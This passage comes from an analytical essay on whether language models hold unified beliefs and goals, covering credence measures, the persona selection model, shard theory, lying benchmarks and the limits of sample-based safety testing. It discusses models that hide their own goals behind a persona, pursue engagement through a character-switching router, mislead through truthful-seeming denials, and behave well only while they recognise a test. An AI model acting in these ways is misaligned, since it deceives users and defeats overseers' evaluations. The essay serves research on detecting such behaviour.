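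To measure how strongly a model believes a claim $p$, Hofweber and colleagues ask "Is it the case that $p$?" and compute

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of all replies that agree with $p$, and $ds(p)$ is the total for replies that disagree. If a model agrees that Warsaw is the capital of Poland with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its degree of belief is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

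Suppose the model also has a degree of belief of 0.5 that Warsaw is *not* the capital. The two figures add up to 1.25 instead of 1. Hofweber and colleagues explain why this is a problem with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce measures error by squaring the distance between each degree of belief and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If Warsaw is the capital, the model's total error is 0.25² + 0.5², or about 0.31. If it isn't, the error is 0.75² + 0.5², or about 0.81. Lowering both figures by 0.125, so that they add up to 1, reduces the error to about 0.28 in the first case and 0.78 in the second. The consistent figures are closer to the truth in both cases, so anything that aims at truth should prefer them.

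The measure tests only how a model judges a claim, which is a drawback when pathways compete. Davidson and colleagues trained models on altered facts, and those models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new. The measure would assign them a high degree of belief in both answers and would not show that they produced only one.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward answers they believe, which may be false. They also describe a conflict of norms, since a model that contradicts itself may have failed to be consistent or may have succeeded in learning from inconsistent text. To tell which, researchers would need to control the consistency of the training text. In related work with such text, they found that a model's internal probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was, which they take as support for the view that rational norms have an effect.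 This support seems weak, because a model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would show the same pattern.

The argument also depends on the assumption that there is only one believer. Two people can disagree about Poland's capital without either being inconsistent. Likewise, if each pathway had its own beliefs, or if one model could play several characters with different beliefs, contradictions between those pathways or characters would not necessarily be irrational.

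### The agent as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a user mainly talks to a character. A language model learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional beings by learning to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. It makes sense to say that the Assistant has beliefs and goals, just as readers talk about what Hamlet wants, even if it is risky to say this of the model itself. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

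The view fits emergent misalignment well, because someone who secretly writes insecure code is likely to be malicious in other ways too. *A Case for Model Persona Research* similarly defines personas as "collections of correlated propensities". The one-agent view may also explain some contradictions, since a single actor given inconsistent stage directions might contradict himself too. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that this was correct, answered "No", and then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who says "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about it, perhaps because they look like tricks.

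This explanation is hard to test. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know better. When a model makes an odd mistake, Marks and colleagues count neither case as evidence against their view. Only text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character would count. That is consistent, but it means few mistakes could count against the theory. The theory also explains little about the pathways themselves. For example, the attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 suppresses repeated words whoever is supposed to be speaking.

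Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only agent. At one extreme, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to hide them. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears. If training rewards a system for keeping users engaged, a router could learn to switch characters whenever a user gets bored. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

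An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences can also appear in text the model writes for other speakers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the version of the model without the later training usually gave the two results similar probabilities. This counts against the idea that the trained model only predicts text. But the model may have goals of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other speaker, and Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle which explanation is right.

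Beliefs might also belong to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each beginning. Across 30 cases per subject, the choice of beginning typically accounted for about half of the variation between answers to the same case. Answers after one beginning still helped predict answers after another. The weights therefore seem to supply a common starting point, from which separate runs of reasoning can lead to different beliefs.

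Shard theory, which AI safety researchers proposed in 2022, divides goals rather than beliefs. It holds that learning from rewards builds up many separate drives, or shards, each of which becomes active in situations like those that produced it. The active shards together produce what looks like one agent's choice. This would explain why some alignment training changes behaviour only in narrow contexts. It fits less well with training whose effects spread to unrelated subjects, unless the shards share a common cause. Norby's objection applies here too, because unless researchers can predict when a shard will be active, the theory just restates that a model pursues different things at different times.

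### Lying without a liar

Lying is usually defined as saying something one believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests models for lying by comparing what they say under pressure with beliefs that stay the same across several related questions. It reports that larger models pass these consistency checks more often, which makes the comparison more meaningful for those models.

But the related questions and the pressured statement come from different situations. A model might answer "Warsaw" to every neutral question and "London" under pressure because a copying pathway determines its answer there. It would then contradict its usual belief without any attempt to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly notes that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts an earlier one may be honest.

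The paper, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests checking whether the behaviour depends on what the other party thinks. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers could test a model by varying whether the user can check a claim. A falsehood that appears only when the user can't check would be much better evidence of deception than a contradiction. A plain copying pathway should produce "London" whether or not the user can check.

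A system can also mislead people without any character lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, and Bob's denial would be truthful. A rule that forbids the Assistant to lie would not cover this. Developers could instead ask whether the system withholds information that it would readily use in another situation. But this wider criterion would also cover many innocent failures of recall, so it needs something like the test with the sceptical owner.

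### Asking a model what it knows

If a model's beliefs depend on the situation, one question shows only what it believes in one situation. This may matter little for the strongest models in ordinary cases. Smolin and Wilder found that a single request for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined. It matters more after a long conversation, where Geng and colleagues found large shifts in both the positions models stated and the actions they chose.

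Lewis's two rules suit different purposes. Someone who worries that a model could explain how to make a weapon should use the looser rule and ask whether the knowledge is available in *any* situation, because a refusal or a wrong answer under one wording is weak reassurance. Someone who wants to rely on a model's medical advice should use the stricter rule and ask whether the answer is the same in *every* relevant situation. The same model can fail both tests if some wordings draw out dangerous knowledge and others produce unreliable advice.

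### Judging safety from samples

Developers often test a model on many prompts and infer that it is safe if it behaves well. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on similar prompts is very probably below 0.1%. But suppose a harmful pathway determines the answer only on a kind of prompt that occurs once in 100,000. The 3,000 tests have about a 3% chance of including such a prompt. If the model then answers a million similar prompts a day, the harmful pathway will produce about ten of those answers.

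Repeating the same prompts shows how reliably a model answers them, but it is poor evidence of how the model will answer when the context changes. The model that Xu and colleagues studied had answered every question correctly 30 times, yet it got most of them wrong once the researchers added misleading context.

A single agent with stable goals would be easier to predict from tests in one respect, because the aims it revealed there would also apply elsewhere. But such an agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A model whose goals changed with the situation would be less able to sustain such a plan across thousands of separate conversations, though it could still do harm in any one of them. Developers who don't know which kind of model they have should vary the conditions known to change which pathway determines the answer, such as the wording of a request, the amount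 of irrelevant text before it and the name of the character the model is playing.
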